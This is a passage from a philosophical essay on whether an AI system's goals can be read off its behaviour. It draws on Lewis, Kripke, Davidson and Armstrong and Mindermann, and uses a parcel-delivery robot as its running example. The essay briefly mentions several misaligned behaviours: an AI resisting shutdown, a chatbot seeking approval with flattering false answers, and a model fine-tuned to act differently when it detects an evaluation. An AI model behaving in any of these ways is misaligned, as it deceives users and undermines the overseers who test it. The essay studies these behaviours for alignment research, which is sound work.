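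The indeterminacy also disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the agent. Then for any c other than 0, some outcome would make 1 + cu negative, and credences can't be negative. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unlimited, and see even less reason to think that someone must have unlimited preferences to have beliefs and desires at all.

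### A trilemma for the interpreter

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use the product result against interpretationism, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Interpretationists who rely on the existing theorems, they argue, face at least one of three problems:

- *Underdetermination*: the preferences fit several sets of credences that disagree about which of two things is more likely.
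- *Inapplicability*: the theorem requires preferences that no actual agent comes close to having.
- *Inaccessibility*: the interpreter needs to know something that the physical facts don't reveal.

Jeffrey's theory has an underdetermination problem. Savage's theorem yields a unique set of credences, but it requires preferences about acts that would have the same consequence in every state of the world. For the robot, one such act would put a dry parcel in the householder's hands whether or not the house had burned down with her inside. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, she would need preferences about an act with the same consequence whether or not it does. Agents who consider an act impossible may have no preferences about it, and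 nobody can set up a choice that would reveal any preferences they do have.

Other repairs to Jeffrey's theory lead to inaccessibility, because they add facts that an interpreter can't discover from a person's choices. James Joyce adds basic facts about which of two propositions she is more confident in, and these don't follow from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. She might prefer to learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine, rather than that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but not between the two conditionals.

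Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. The theorems of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey assume more about preferences than the decision theories require, and Lewis did not need the extra assumptions. Lewis relied on how people would respond to different evidence, and on limits to what it is reasonable to believe and desire.

Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences from choices by taking options away. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path and another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To check that he prefers continuing to stopping, we make it impossible for him to change lanes. When he notices this, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and stop. His choice doesn't reveal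 what he originally preferred, because taking away the option gave him new evidence. Engineers who block a robot's usual route to find out its goals should expect the same problem.

A person's evidence can also rule out some odd interpretations that fit every choice. Williams describes an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that she can do only what she in fact does. Since she never sees an alternative, her behaviour always maximises expected utility, whatever she wants. Elliott answers that nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had a normal life would come to believe this. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that to use a person's evidence in this way, the interpreter must already know how she understood it and what she believed before. Elliott replies that the interpreter can solve for experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, so no part of the interpretation has to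 come first.

This reply seems right about what Lewis thought, and it removes the trilemma's main premise. But it doesn't show that choices settle beliefs and desires. Elliott agrees with Lewis that very different interpretations can fit the evidence and behaviour equally well, so we have to use limits on what is reasonable to choose between them. Neither side thinks that engineers could work out the robot's goal just from a complete list of what it would do.

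### Why no test can tell these rivals apart

We know what behaviour would reveal a goal modelled on quaddition, even if we need a heavier parcel or a robot with a bigger memory to see it. By contrast, no behaviour would distinguish Lewis's perverse interpretations from the sensible one. We test the robot by giving it some evidence and seeing what it does. But an interpretation satisfies fit only if it gets the robot's behaviour right for every possible course of evidence, including those that nobody could arrange. The sensible and perverse interpretations both satisfy fit, so they make the same prediction about every test.

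Better sensors don't remove this ambiguity. If engineers fit every parcel with a tracker that reports to the robot, worlds where the parcel appears to be in the house are no longer equivalent to worlds where it appears to be in the canal. But a world where the tracker is accurate is still equivalent to one where it sends the same signals from somewhere else. So if the robot wants parcels in houses and trusts its tracker, we can interpret it equally well as wanting them in the canal and thinking the tracker is wrong.

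Kripke's sceptic and Armstrong and Mindermann's contrary planner also yield rival interpretations that no test can exclude, but those interpretations assume that the robot is bad at pursuing its goal. The perverse robot, by contrast, updates its credences on its evidence by the standard rule and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. So even if we assume that a system reasons and chooses flawlessly by these standards, we can't conclude that it wants what it appears to want.

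The perverse robot's goal isn't grue-like either, since "parcels in the canal" is as ordinary a goal as "parcels at doors". Only its beliefs are bizarre. The two robots could still behave differently if somebody altered their beliefs without going through their sensors. For example, the perverse robot might stop leaving parcels at doors if an engineer deleted its belief in the vandal. But the engineer would have to know which part of the machinery is the belief.

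In 1974 Lewis wrote that if anyone showed him that all the known constraints on interpretation allowed two perfect but different solutions, he would conclude only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". In 1983, having given such a proof himself, he held that a correct interpretation must not only fit the subject's behaviour but also make the subject largely reasonable and favour natural contents over ones like grue. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it foolhardy to hope that some undiscovered constraint will complete the decision-theoretic approach. They think constraints weak enough for ordinary agents to satisfy are too weak to determine what those agents believe and want.

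## Does assuming that the agent is reasonable settle its goal?

The robot that wants parcels in the canal acts sensibly on its beliefs, but those beliefs are implausible. Without any evidence, it is fairly sure that a vandal is waiting for it to leave and that passers-by rescue whatever lands in the water. When people interpret each other, they rarely consider that someone might hold beliefs like these, because they assume that others are broadly reasonable. Philosophers call this assumption charity, and it may narrow down the robot's goal where behaviour alone cannot.

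### Three principles called charity

Lewis's principle of *rationalisation* is that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to people should give them good reasons for what they do. This excludes the contrary-planner interpretation, in which the robot wants to prevent deliveries but always chooses the worst means of doing so. It doesn't exclude the interpretation in which the robot wants the parcels to end up in the canal and expects vandals to throw them in. If there really were vandals about, leaving parcels at doors would be a good way to achieve that goal.

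In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig separates two strands in Davidson's principle of charity. The interpreter has to find the speaker largely rational, or the speaker won't count as an agent at all, and also has to assume that the speaker's beliefs, especially about her surroundings, are largely true. The assumption of truth helps us interpret a speaker who says "ambulance" as a white van goes by. If she is usually right about what goes by, we can work out what the word means by noting what is there each time she uses it. If she says it of vans with sirens and never of bakery vans, it probably means ambulance.

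Requiring the robot's beliefs to be true rules out the robot that expects vandals, but only if the requirement covers beliefs about things the robot never observes, because that robot is right about every door and street it senses. The requirement does less to rule out odd desires, since desires are neither true nor false. A robot whose beliefs are all true could still want to turn left at the bakery for its own sake.

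Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true can also exclude the right interpretation. Suppose someone paints a convincing door on a wall and the robot leaves a parcel in front of it. To make the robot's belief true, we would have to say that it knew it was at a wall and wanted to leave the parcel there. The better interpretation is that it mistook the painting for a real door. Davidson allowed for errors that we can explain, but then we need to know which errors an agent could reasonably make.

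A principle of *humanity*, a term the philosopher Richard Grandy introduced in 1973, addresses this directly. Under it, we ascribe the beliefs and values that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. Lewis's own "principle of charity" was of this kind. As Elliott sets it out, a single way of learning from evidence should produce roughly our beliefs from our experiences and roughly Karl's from his, and a single set of basic values should likewise yield both our desires and Karl's. Lewis later wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", and a bedrock craving to turn left at the bakery is hardly more intelligible. Lewis also limited which hypotheses a subject can find plausible before seeing any evidence, and which contents beliefs and desires can have.

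The three principles treat the robot's rival interpretations differently.

| What the robot wants and believes | Rationalisation | Truth | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to prevent deliveries, and always picks the worst means | Excludes | Allows | Allows |
| Wants parcels in the canal, and expects vandals | Allows | Excludes | Excludes |
| Thinks that the street vanishes behind it | Allows | Excludes | Excludes |
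| Wants to annoy householders, and is wrong about what annoys them | Allows | Allows | Excludes |
| Wants each of its own movements for its own sake | Allows | Allows | Excludes |

Humanity allows us to attribute a wish to prevent deliveries, since a rival courier firm might have the same wish. Truth allows us to attribute a wish to annoy people, since one false belief among thousands of true ones is a minor fault. Humanity rules out this second attribution, since the robot would hold its false belief whatever its sensors registered, and no reasonable way of learning would have that result.

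### Piper's objection

In *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that Lewis's principles add nothing to our understanding of Karl, because they are "trivially confirmed by any and all instances of Karl's behavior". If Karl sets fire to his own house, we can say that he wanted the insurance money, attention or warmth. Piper adds that Karl's behaviour is then no longer independent evidence about his desires, since we always postulate some hidden final desire that it serves. If we interpret ourselves in the same way, our own final desires become just as obscure.

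This seems right as an objection to rationalisation alone. The trivial reward function is a mathematical version of the same point. But behaviour can count against a particular attribution. Suppose we say that the robot took the longer road because it wants to save time and thinks the bridge is closed. We must then expect it to take the bridge once it learns the bridge is open. If it doesn't, we were wrong about its goal or its beliefs.

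Lewis's requirement of fit takes account of what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. Such dispositions matter because a man can be afraid of clowns without ever meeting one, partly because he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. Elliott stresses this feature of Lewis's theory because critics often miss it. They imagine one judge who compares Karl's beliefs with his evidence and another who compares his actions with his desires, and they take the best compromise to be the correct interpretation. Neither judge considers Karl's dispositions.

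The principle of humanity stops an interpreter from rationalising everything a creature does by attributing the trivial reward to it. If we can make sense of a creature only by supposing that it wants every twitch for its own sake, then perhaps nothing in it is close enough to a desire to count as one. Lewis's principles taken together can therefore fail to fit a creature, so they are not trivial.

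Elliott also denies that Lewis wanted to make Karl as rational as possible. If we interpreted the chess program that loses 98 games out of 100 that way, we would have to say that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes, because then it never blunders. We would have to reject "it wants to win", since a program with that goal would not keep making such bad moves if it were fully rational. Lewis thought that everyday psychology credits people with only "a modicum of rationality", and he warned against interpretations that find too much of it.

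Ludwig defends a similar standard against psychologists who claim that people are mostly irrational. In one experiment, students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. They have to turn over as few as possible to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, but many students choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that we can call this a mistake only because we already assume that the students understood the task and were trying to solve it.

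Piper has another complaint, which these replies do not answer. She says charity relies on the comforting idea that Karl is basically like us, and so hides real differences between his motives and ours. This risk is much greater when we interpret machines than when we interpret people from other cultures.

### Any policy, any reward

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, so that AI systems could serve those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

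p(R) = π.

The planner that ignores its reward function is enough to prove this. The theorem is about people, but it doesn't depend on the agent being human, so we can apply it to the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and always succeeds |
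| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | It wants to avoid exactly the moves it makes, and always fails |
| Indifferent: outputs the robot's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing, and delivers parcels anyway |

The uncertainty can make an attempt to help go badly. Suppose an assistant is handling a parcel for a man who wants it either at his door or in the canal, and the assistant can't tell which. The man assigns 1 to the outcome he wants and −1 to the opposite one, so a wrong guess leaves him 2 worse off than the best choice would. Leaving the parcel in the depot is safer, with a reward of 0, but it still leaves him 1 worse off, whichever outcome he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that every policy risks at least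 half of the greatest possible loss when nothing is known about the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, a preference for simpler hypotheses, doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. It seems the obvious remedy because "It wants to deliver parcels and is fairly sensible" sounds much simpler than a list of rewards for every move at every corner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

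Suppose the simplest pair that fits the robot's policy has a program L bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which might take 100 bits, gives a program for the policy itself. Another instruction, of perhaps 200 bits, turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward. This gives the indifferent pair, which therefore needs at most L + 300 bits. The exact figures don't matter, because any reasonable programming language can express these steps briefly. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs.

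The same reasoning applies to a sensible pair and its opposite. If (p, D) is a sensible planner with the goal of delivering, then (−p, −D), the contrary planner with the goal of preventing deliveries, is longer by only two minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, since nothing is simpler than 0 for everything, and neither does requiring a simple planner, since "take the highest reward" is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the trivial reward in the rest.

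So far the argument shows only that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. A preference for simplicity usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so 30 extra bits would make a pair about a billion times less probable. A sensible pair could therefore still be far more probable than the degenerate ones if it were the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair for a human being is not the simplest, because it has to contain a lot of information about human error. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how far each such choice departs from what the person really wants.

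The assumption that the agent is reasonable also has to settle questions that people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people who debate a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational. A description of someone's goals and mistakes therefore contains information about the person giving the description, and that information isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their case a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

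The conjecture is less convincing for some machines. If the robot's software consists of a route planner and a score for deliveries, the shortest description of its policy may well contain both, and the sensible pair may then be simpler than any degenerate one. Simplicity still does little to rule out the contrary planner, because a programming language with "minimise" built in instead of "maximise" could make the contrary pair shorter. For a large neural network, nobody knows whether the shortest description of its policy would contain anything like a planner and a goal.

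### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the principle of charity in radical interpretation.

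Engineers have often used a crude assumption of this kind, namely that people choose better options more often than worse ones but make random errors. The assumption works badly when people keep making the same mistake. If the robot skids into the canal every January, someone who expects only random errors will eventually conclude that ending up there is one of its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in a method, then under review, that starts from this assumption and adjusts the planner to fit an agent that makes systematic errors. The method still needs that starting point, because without it there would be no basis for choosing among the pairs of planner and goal that fit the agent's behaviour.

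The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the theorem has much practical importance. Armstrong's later post *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* recounts that Russell pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agrees, but says we find this ridiculous because we know that champions want to win and can recognise a good move, and the moves don't contain this knowledge.

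The post proposes using language models as a source of such assumptions. This is sensible for working out what people want, since a model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about how people judge each other. It is riskier for working out another AI system's goals, because the assumptions are about people.

### Human values as a guide to machines

The values in Lewis's principle are also human ones. Elliott notes that Lewis would doubtless have allowed that Martians could have different basic desires. Engineers who ask what a trained system wants often need to find out whether its values resemble ours, so they can't start by assuming that they do.

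The agent that learned to play CoinRun shows how the assumption can fail. A person who reached the coin at the end of level after level would probably want the coin, and an interpreter who relied on human values would have said the same of the agent. It turned out to be heading for the end of the level. The assumption can also make a system look worse than it is. People fear death and resent being ordered about, so an interpreter may read those feelings into an AI system that resists a shutdown, when it may only be trying to finish a task.

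We could drop the assumption about values and require only that the system's beliefs be reasonable. This excludes the robot that expects vandals, but it doesn't settle what the robot wants. In the earlier example, the sensible robot gave a credence of 0.6 to leaving the parcel and the householder getting it, and 0.1 to leaving it and a vandal throwing it in the canal. Suppose we keep these credences but change the values of the two outcomes from 10 and −20 to 5 and 10. The weighted sum is still 4 (3 + 1 instead of 6 − 2), so the robot still leaves the parcel at the door, but the outcome it would like best is now that a vandal throws the parcel in the canal.

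This robot has reasonable beliefs. We can adjust its other values so that it refuses to throw parcels in the canal itself and hurries back if it sees a vandal at work. It then resembles a person who hopes for an accident but would never cause one or stand by and watch. Some people have desires like that, so we may not be able to rule this robot out with much confidence, even if we use the principle of humanity.

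### Others of its kind

Perhaps we should judge whether the robot is reasonable by the standards of its own kind instead of ours. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers, Volume I*, concluded that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind, and compared him to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state in that model counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what the state normally does. Lewis says that a defective calculator in that state still has the number in register 17, even if the state does something else in it.

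For this reason, Elliott denies that Lewis was an interpretationist in the usual sense. Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states, so Karl may want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone does not include that desire.

Suppose that in most robots of our model, a certain circuit state makes them head for the right door, look for detours and protect parcels from rain. On Lewis's view, that state is the desire to deliver, so a robot in that state still wants to deliver even if a crossed wire makes the state send it to the canal. This may be a good diagnosis of the fault, but the engineers also need to know that the robot will throw parcels in the canal, since in safety work the exceptional machine often matters most.

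It is also unclear what a language model's kind would be. It might include only exact copies of the model, other networks produced by the same training procedure, every version adapted from the same original, or all language models. The choice matters because if further training has given one version a new goal, comparing it with the other versions could make the new goal look like a defect in the old one. Lewis accepted that if several kinds could be Karl's and they lead to different interpretations, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. He also admitted that people's brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. The same could be true of separately trained networks.

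Even when we know what kind of agent we are interpreting, we still need to know what it would be reasonable for agents of that kind to want. Ludwig suggests that with people we can rely on what we know about our own psychology, because others have similar bodies and live in similar surroundings. With AI systems, the nearest substitute is knowledge of how training shapes goals. The CoinRun agent's training gave it equal reason to seek the coin and the end of the level, but no reason to care about, say, the number of clouds in the background. An engineer who argues this way relies on a hypothesis about training, which experiments can check, instead of an assumption about human nature. That hypothesis leaves both the coin and the end of the level as candidates, and we can decide between them by moving the coin and seeing where the agent goes.

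### What do language models want?

Interpretationists hold that a language model wants something if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour well enough. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many situations that we can describe independently, and is easy to use. The stone's craving for cheese is a poor explanation, since it predicts only that the stone will stay where it is. A complete account of a model's weights would be more accurate than any talk of wanting, but nobody could use it to guess the next reply in a conversation.

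In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine how well language models meet the interpretationist's conditions. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The question is then whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that many models can only produce text, because some models control robot arms and a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires.

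Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from experiments with economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the receiver, refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played the receiver. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as the receiver if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to agents that use code editors and web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. They find all this evidence suggestive but not decisive.

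Suppose that goals do explain the higher offers. The model's goal may be to be fair, to have its offer accepted, or to write what a person would write after playing the other part. Each of these goals makes the offer rational and requires no strange beliefs. A human interpreter might favour fairness because many people care about it, but we can't assume that a model cares about the same things people do.

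Davidson argued that only creatures with a language can have beliefs and desires. As Ludwig explains, if a dog barks up a tree, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it thinks a cat is there or a furry animal with pointed ears. Davidson thought only speech forms a pattern rich enough to support such distinctions. By that standard, our delivery robot has no goals, though a chatbot at least produces the right kind of evidence for having them.

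That evidence is weaker if the chatbot's words mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist will reply that whether a model has intentions depends on how well they explain its behaviour, so the dispute is again about behaviour. *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* denies that the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT has beliefs and desires of the human kind. If so, we can't find out what it wants by imagining ourselves in its place, which is how people usually apply the principle of humanity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, nevertheless want research on models' beliefs and desires to start from behaviour,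 because they consider current ways of identifying them from a model's internal workings too fragile.

The most natural charitable interpretation of a chatbot is that it wants to help the person it is talking to. Its training supports equally well the interpretation that it wants approval. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, developers have people or other AI systems rate a model's responses, then adjust the model to produce more of the highly rated kind. A chatbot that wanted approval would usually give helpful answers too. The two goals lead to different answers when someone would be happier with a false one, as when an author asks whether a bad novel is ready to publish.

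## Are some goals better candidates than others because they are more natural?

The delivery robot's behaviour may fit both "deliver parcels" and "queliver parcels", where quelivering means delivering parcels under 20 kilograms and taking the rest to the canal. Quelivering seems a contrived goal for any agent. Goodman would have explained this impression by our habits, as he explained our preference for "green" over "grue". Lewis thought it reflected a difference between the goals themselves. On his view, some properties are objectively more natural than others, and a correct interpretation assigns the more natural content unless other considerations override that preference.

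Lewis counted every class of things as a property, even one whose only members are the Moon and all left shoes, so any two things share infinitely many properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains why this is too broad. If to change is to gain or lose a property, then everything is always changing. If things are similar to the extent that they share properties, then any two things are as similar as any other two. So we need a much smaller group of properties, which Lewis called natural. Things that share natural properties really resemble each other, and these properties matter to what things can cause. Lewis also needed them for his theories of laws and causation, so he didn't introduce them just to answer Kripke.

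Physicists discover the perfectly natural properties, such as having a certain electric charge. Other properties are natural to some degree, and Lewis hinted that we could measure the degree by defining each property in terms of the perfectly natural ones. The shorter the definition, the more natural the property. The definitions of cats, pencils and puddles would be long, but those of thoroughly miscellaneous classes would be far longer. According to the Encyclopedia, whether this works is an open question.

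Some objects are also better candidates than others. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of ever-changing matter always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the better candidate because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where he ends. By the same standard, it is easier to have a goal about a parcel than about the parcel-shaped volume of air a metre to its left.

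Lewis's example about desires is a person who seems to want a long life. She might instead want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If she was born on a Tuesday, and no evidence would make her doubt it, either desire would lead her to eat her vegetables and look both ways before crossing the road. Lewis holds that we should attribute the plain desire for a long life because it is more "eligible", meaning its content is less unnatural.

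### Addition wins by default

Lewis conceded to Kripke's sceptic that we can misinterpret anything a person says, or anything written in his brain, as an instruction to quadd. He also conceded that dispositions might not help, because a person faced with an enormous sum might neither add nor quadd, but put his homework aside and complain that it was too hard.

Lewis then defended the answer that many people give first, which is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. The person has no intention to do different things in different cases, so he intends to add. The sceptic will ask why adding counts as doing the same thing. Lewis replies that instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. The difference is one of degree. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction",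 since its definition has to join two cases with an "or".

The sceptic searched the person's mind and behaviour and found nothing that favoured addition. According to Lewis, the person intends to add even if all their states fit addition and quaddition equally well, because "addition can win by default".

The same reasoning gives the robot a definite goal even where its dispositions don't settle which goal it has. The robot would behave the same way whether its goal were plain delivery or delivery with an exception for addresses too long for it to read. The exception makes the second goal less natural, so the robot's goal is plain delivery.

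Lewis didn't think that quadding was impossible to intend. Suppose you already mean addition by "addition" and quaddition by "quaddition". Tomorrow you tell yourself that it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from now on, and you resolve to do it. That resolution doesn't fit well with an intention to add, so the default assumption that you intend to add no longer applies. But you needed a special resolution to intend quadding, whereas people can intend to add without one.

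Training could play the same part for a robot as a resolution does for a person. Suppose the robot's makers rewarded it for putting heavy parcels in the canal, and it now weighs every parcel before it sets off and plans its route accordingly. The interpretation that it simply wants to deliver parcels doesn't explain why it weighs them. Santos-Grueiro trained a real language model in a similar way, fine-tuning it to respond differently to prompts that contained explicit signs of an evaluation. If the robot has no scales and nothing in its training depended on weight, we have no evidence against the default interpretation.

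On Lewis's theory, a training history matters mainly through the states it leaves behind and what those states normally cause. A reward that left no trace in the robot would not give it the goal of quelivering. An engineer who finds a reward for quelivering in the training records has good reason to look for its effects, but still has to find them before attributing that goal to the robot.

### A default is not a prediction

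Lewis held that being natural enough is part of what it is to be the content of a mental state. He warned against reading this as the psychological claim that people's beliefs and desires happen to concern fairly natural properties, or as advice to boldly assume so when we interpret each other. He compared it with his theory of laws, on which a regularity is a law of nature if it belongs to the system that describes the world with the best combination of simplicity and strength. On that theory, it is no surprise that laws turn out to be simple, and no evidence could show otherwise.

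This limits what an engineer can do with the principle. Suppose nobody has yet given the robot a heavy parcel. On Lewis's view, the robot is no more likely to take the parcel to the door just because delivering is more natural than quelivering. An interpretation has to fit all the facts, including what the robot would do with the parcel, and we apply the default only after taking those facts into account. If the robot is disposed to throw heavy parcels in the canal, that disposition is evidence against plain delivery even if nobody knows about it.

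So testers cannot use the principle to rule out rival goals they haven't tested. It can settle what the goal is when two rivals differ only in situations the robot could never meet, but then the answer makes no difference to what this robot does. Nor does it let us predict what would happen if the makers gave the robot a bigger memory. The robot might then put parcels with million-character addresses in the canal, and we would say that the change had given it a new goal.

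Naturalness also does little to rule out the interpretation that the robot wants parcels in the canal and expects vandals to put them there, because canals and vandals are not artificial categories like grue.

### Simplicity and self-knowledge

Kripke had already rejected an appeal to the simplicity of addition. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but the sceptic denies there is any fact for these hypotheses to be about. This is a good reply to someone who offers simplicity as evidence of what a person meant. But Lewis treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that the person meant addition, so he can say that there is such a fact and that the sceptic looked for it in the wrong place.

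The sceptic may then ask why the most natural interpretation should be the correct one. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) raises a similar challenge about grammars. If we stipulate that the real grammar of English is the one that assigns the most natural meanings to words, why not choose the one with the second most natural meanings, or the least natural? A principle that preferred less natural goals would favour quelivering over delivering. Lewis answers that without some limit of this kind, the problem of interpretation has no solution. That shows that we need a limit, but not that it has to be this one. A better answer is that naturalness also bears on which expectations are reasonable. We expect the next emerald to be green and not grue, so a principle that interpreted people as expecting grue emeralds would make them out to be unreasonable.

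Kripke and Wright also object that people don't infer what they mean. You don't have to look for the simplest explanation of your past answers to know that 125 is the answer that fits what you meant by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis faces the same difficulty, because people normally have an authority about what they mean that nobody has about how natural a property is.

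Schwarz points out that even if "it's raining" were indeterminate between two interpretations, it would still be true that "it's raining" means that it's raining, because the words we use to state the meaning have the same indeterminacy. This suggests a partial reply. If you say that by "plus" you mean plus, you will be right whichever function the word stands for. This explains why you can't easily go wrong in saying what you mean, but it doesn't explain how you recognise that 125 fits what you mean.

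The objection hardly matters for robots, because a system can have a goal without knowing what the goal is. The Encyclopedia also reports an objection that Lewis's theory can't explain why you *should* answer 125, but a goal doesn't need to justify anything.

### Where definitions start

Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to Kripke's example, because he sees "no obvious notion of naturalness" that covers both properties, such as green, and mathematical functions, such as addition. Two green things resemble each other, and a physicist might explain how. It is much less clear what it means for two sums to resemble each other, or how anyone could define addition in terms of electric charge. Lewis simply asserts that addition is more natural than quaddition.

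Goals like the robot's avoid part of this difficulty, since they concern parcels and doors, which are physical things. But a definition of a door in terms of particles would be enormous, because doors can be made of wood, glass or steel, they can slide or swing, and whether something is a door depends largely on what people use it for.

In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2007) uses the length of such definitions to argue against Lewis. He first shows how naturalness can exclude some crazy interpretations. Suppose "London" refers to Sydney, and we adjust the meanings of all the other words so that the same sentences stay true. To define a word's new meaning, we have to give its ordinary meaning and then describe the swap, so the definition is longer. Naturalness therefore favors the ordinary interpretation.

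Someone can also build a crazy interpretation from scratch. Some people's whole theory of the world might be that something is a dog and something isn't. We can interpret them as talking about the numbers 0 and 1, with "dog" true of 0 and false of 1, which makes everything they say true. The logician Leon Henkin proved that any consistent theory has an interpretation built in this way. If the theory could be true of a world with only *n* things, we can use *n* numbers and give each word's meaning by listing the numbers it applies to.

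The list of numbers may be very long, but its length doesn't depend on what the world is made of. Williams imagines a world just like ours down to the level of quarks, except that quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of smaller ones still. Each extra layer lengthens a physical definition of "dog" but not the list. In a world with enough layers, the list is shorter than the definition, and by Lewis's measure the people there are talking about numbers when they think they are talking about dogs. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean.

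Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, replies that this interpretation, on which ordinary remarks are about numbers, fails to make sense of what people do. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge, and it is hard to see why he would if the remark were about numbers. The walk could itself be interpreted as a mathematical reply in an elaborate sign language, so Weatherson adds an example in which people went to more trouble than anyone would to make a mathematical point. He and his family, including an infant, left Lower Manhattan after hearing the mayor say that it was being evacuated before a hurricane.

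The same reply rules out interpreting the robot's goal in terms of numbers, because the robot moves parcels and numbers can't be moved. But a version of the problem remains. Suppose a sensor sends a current through a wire in the robot whenever a parcel reaches a door. In terms of physics, it probably takes far fewer words to define a current in a wire than a parcel at a door. If the robot's dispositions didn't settle which of the two it wanted, Lewis's measure would favour the current. That might be the right interpretation for some systems, but a shorter definition shouldn't be enough to make it right.

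Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers several repairs to Lewis's account. One, "macronaturalism", allows some large-scale properties to be natural in their own right. Another, "parochial eligibility", in effect lets interpreters measure eligibility by distance from their own concepts instead of from those of physics. The property of being a door would then be eligible, but only because we happen to have a word for it.

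### Is naturalness a separate requirement?

Some critics of Lewis imagine separate judges of Karl's beliefs and actions who have to reach a compromise. Hattiangadi's version, which Elliott discusses, adds another judge, Ms Naturalness, who cares only about how natural the contents of Karl's attitudes are. A sufficiently natural goal could then be attributed to Karl even if it made him out to be somewhat less reasonable.

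Elliott thinks this misrepresents Lewis. Naturalness was only one of Lewis's limits on what it is reasonable to believe and desire, and these limits mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott doubts that naturalness is essential to Lewis's view and thinks it mostly distracts people from the rest of that view.

Lewis's 1983 text supports Elliott on the main point. Lewis wrote there that it is the principles of charity that favour green over grue and the plain desire for a long life over its rival. Earlier in the same discussion he had described naturalness as a direct constraint on what words refer to, but he was then answering an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He went on to say that it would be better to start with thought. Schwarz concludes in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence that Lewis ever believed the direct version. The philosophers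 Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride claimed to have decisive evidence that he did, but Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, was not convinced.

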